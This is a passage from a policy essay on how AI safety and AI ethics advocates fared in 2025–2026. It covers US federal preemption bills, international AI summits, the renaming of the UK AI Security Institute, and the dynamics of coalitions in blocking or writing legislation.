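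In Congress, a June draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan offered federal rules for advanced AI in return for a three-year limit on state rules. Both communities had reasons to dislike it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

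The two then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from human control. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the very largest would need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

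In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as targets. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

The partners therefore face different threats. The administration has put pressure on discrimination laws such as Colorado's, while the FRONTIER Act would replace state laws on catastrophic risk with a federal law that is stricter in several respects. A safety group might reasonably accept that exchange. An AI ethics group would gain little and would have to trust the courts not to read the ban on new audit rules as covering bias audits.

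Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which a state law that protects people more than the federal one would stand. The more protective law will not always be obvious. For example, a state might require incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, while a federal law requires audits but allows 15 days for reports. A court could compare the laws clause by clause and keep the state's deadline, or compare them as a whole and reject it.

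At the start of December 2026, no federal statute had overridden the states' AI laws. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In January the debate moves to a House with a Democratic majority, and the FRONTIER Act's supporters there are rewriting the bill.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

International AI summits moved away from AI safety's priorities. Britain devoted the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there that warned of catastrophic harm and also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's trade union federation, called the event a missed opportunity, saying it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by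 AI.

In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger objected to the government's reliance on technical experts. They cited seat belts designed around the average male body, which left women in greater danger, and blood-oxygen monitors that worked less well on darker skin. In both cases, technically competent people did not consider everyone who would depend on the device. The examples show why a safety project needs wider expertise, but not that it needs a wider list of risks, since a summit devoted solely to loss of control could still have invited social scientists.

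When the summit moved to Paris in February 2025, it dropped "safety" from its title. The French hosts chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. This time the complaints came from people who wanted more focus on safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the meeting a missed opportunity, as unions had called Bletchley, and Max Tegmark urged countries not to sign. A year later in Delhi, the Indian government organised its summit around people, planet and progress, and gave "safe and trusted AI" one of seven working groups.

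At the Paris summit, safety advocates lost attention mainly to governments that wanted investment, rather than to advocates of AI ethics. President Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the American vice president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. Subjects such as work and the environment gained a place on the programme, but the summit's statement did not bind anyone to act on them.

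When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, it promised to examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. On 14 February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

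This is a clear loss for AI ethics, because a public body openly gave up one of its subjects. It is less certain how much work stopped. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, which suggests it had done little on bias before. The institute dropped harms that raise questions of fairness, but it kept some present harms that police and security agencies already handle, including fraud and child abuse. The government also set up a new team to study criminal misuse.

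The British government had refused to sign the Paris statement three days earlier, partly because it thought the text neglected national security. It was therefore resisting a broader agenda abroad while narrowing its own at home. Neither decision looks like the result of bargaining between AI safety and AI ethics.

### Blocking a measure and writing one

An alliance whose members agree on little should find it easier to block a bill than to write one, because opponents have to agree only that it should fail, while those writing it have to agree on each clause. The 2025 moratorium fits this pattern well. A governor defending states' powers, a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about runaway AI could all oppose it without discussing what the states should do.

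American procedure favours blocking even without an alliance, however. In an invented example, a bill must survive five stages, such as committees, floor votes and a presidential signature, with a 70% chance at each:

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Opponents of the AI regulation moratorium would win about five times in six. The moratorium also put states at risk of losing broadband money, which gave governors a reason unrelated to AI to resist it. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credits "a massive coalition" with the defeat, but a smaller one might have been enough.

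Blocking was less successful in Europe, where the Parliament passed the 2026 amendments that the nine groups behind EDRi's analysis wanted it to reject outright. The groups could claim a smaller success because negotiators kept a weaker version of the registration duty for self-exempted systems, which the Commission had proposed to delete. None of the nine is an AI safety organisation, so this does not show that a joint campaign with such organisations would also have failed.

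These cases suggest that alliances get what they want more easily when they are blocking a measure, but not that such alliances are more stable. The alliance behind SB 1047 survived both the cuts to the bill's powers and the veto. Its partners supported the weakened bill, and two of the bill's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, returned to sponsor SB 53, a weaker law. The coalition against the moratorium won, but the deal between Blackburn and Cruz nearly split it.

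Industry lobbying explains most of the losses better than subordination does. If companies were removing what cost or constrained them most, both communities should have lost provisions, and both did. AI safety lost audits in California and the ban on dangerous releases in New York, while AI ethics lost testing in Colorado and saw Europe's high-risk rules delayed by sixteen months. Lobbying can also explain why Europe's duties on general-purpose models survived, even though the companies concerned are rich and influential. Those duties already applied and affect few developers, whereas the high-risk rules would soon have reached thousands of ordinary firms, so many more people had a reason to ask for a delay.

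Changes of government help explain the shift in priorities in the United States. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered both discrimination and advanced models. Two months later, his administration removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the outside researchers who worked with the American AI Safety Institute. This explanation is weaker in Britain, where Labour had been in power for seven months when it renamed the country's own AI Safety Institute.

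Neither explanation fully explains Europe's code of practice. Companies had a clear interest in a shorter list of compulsory risks, but that alone doesn't explain why loss of control stayed on the list and discrimination came off. The procedure may have mattered more. Elected politicians wrote both communities' concerns into the Act, then left the details to experts, who had to decide which risks came from advanced capabilities. That test favored the AI safety community's concerns, and people who wanted discrimination on the list had to argue that the test itself was wrong.
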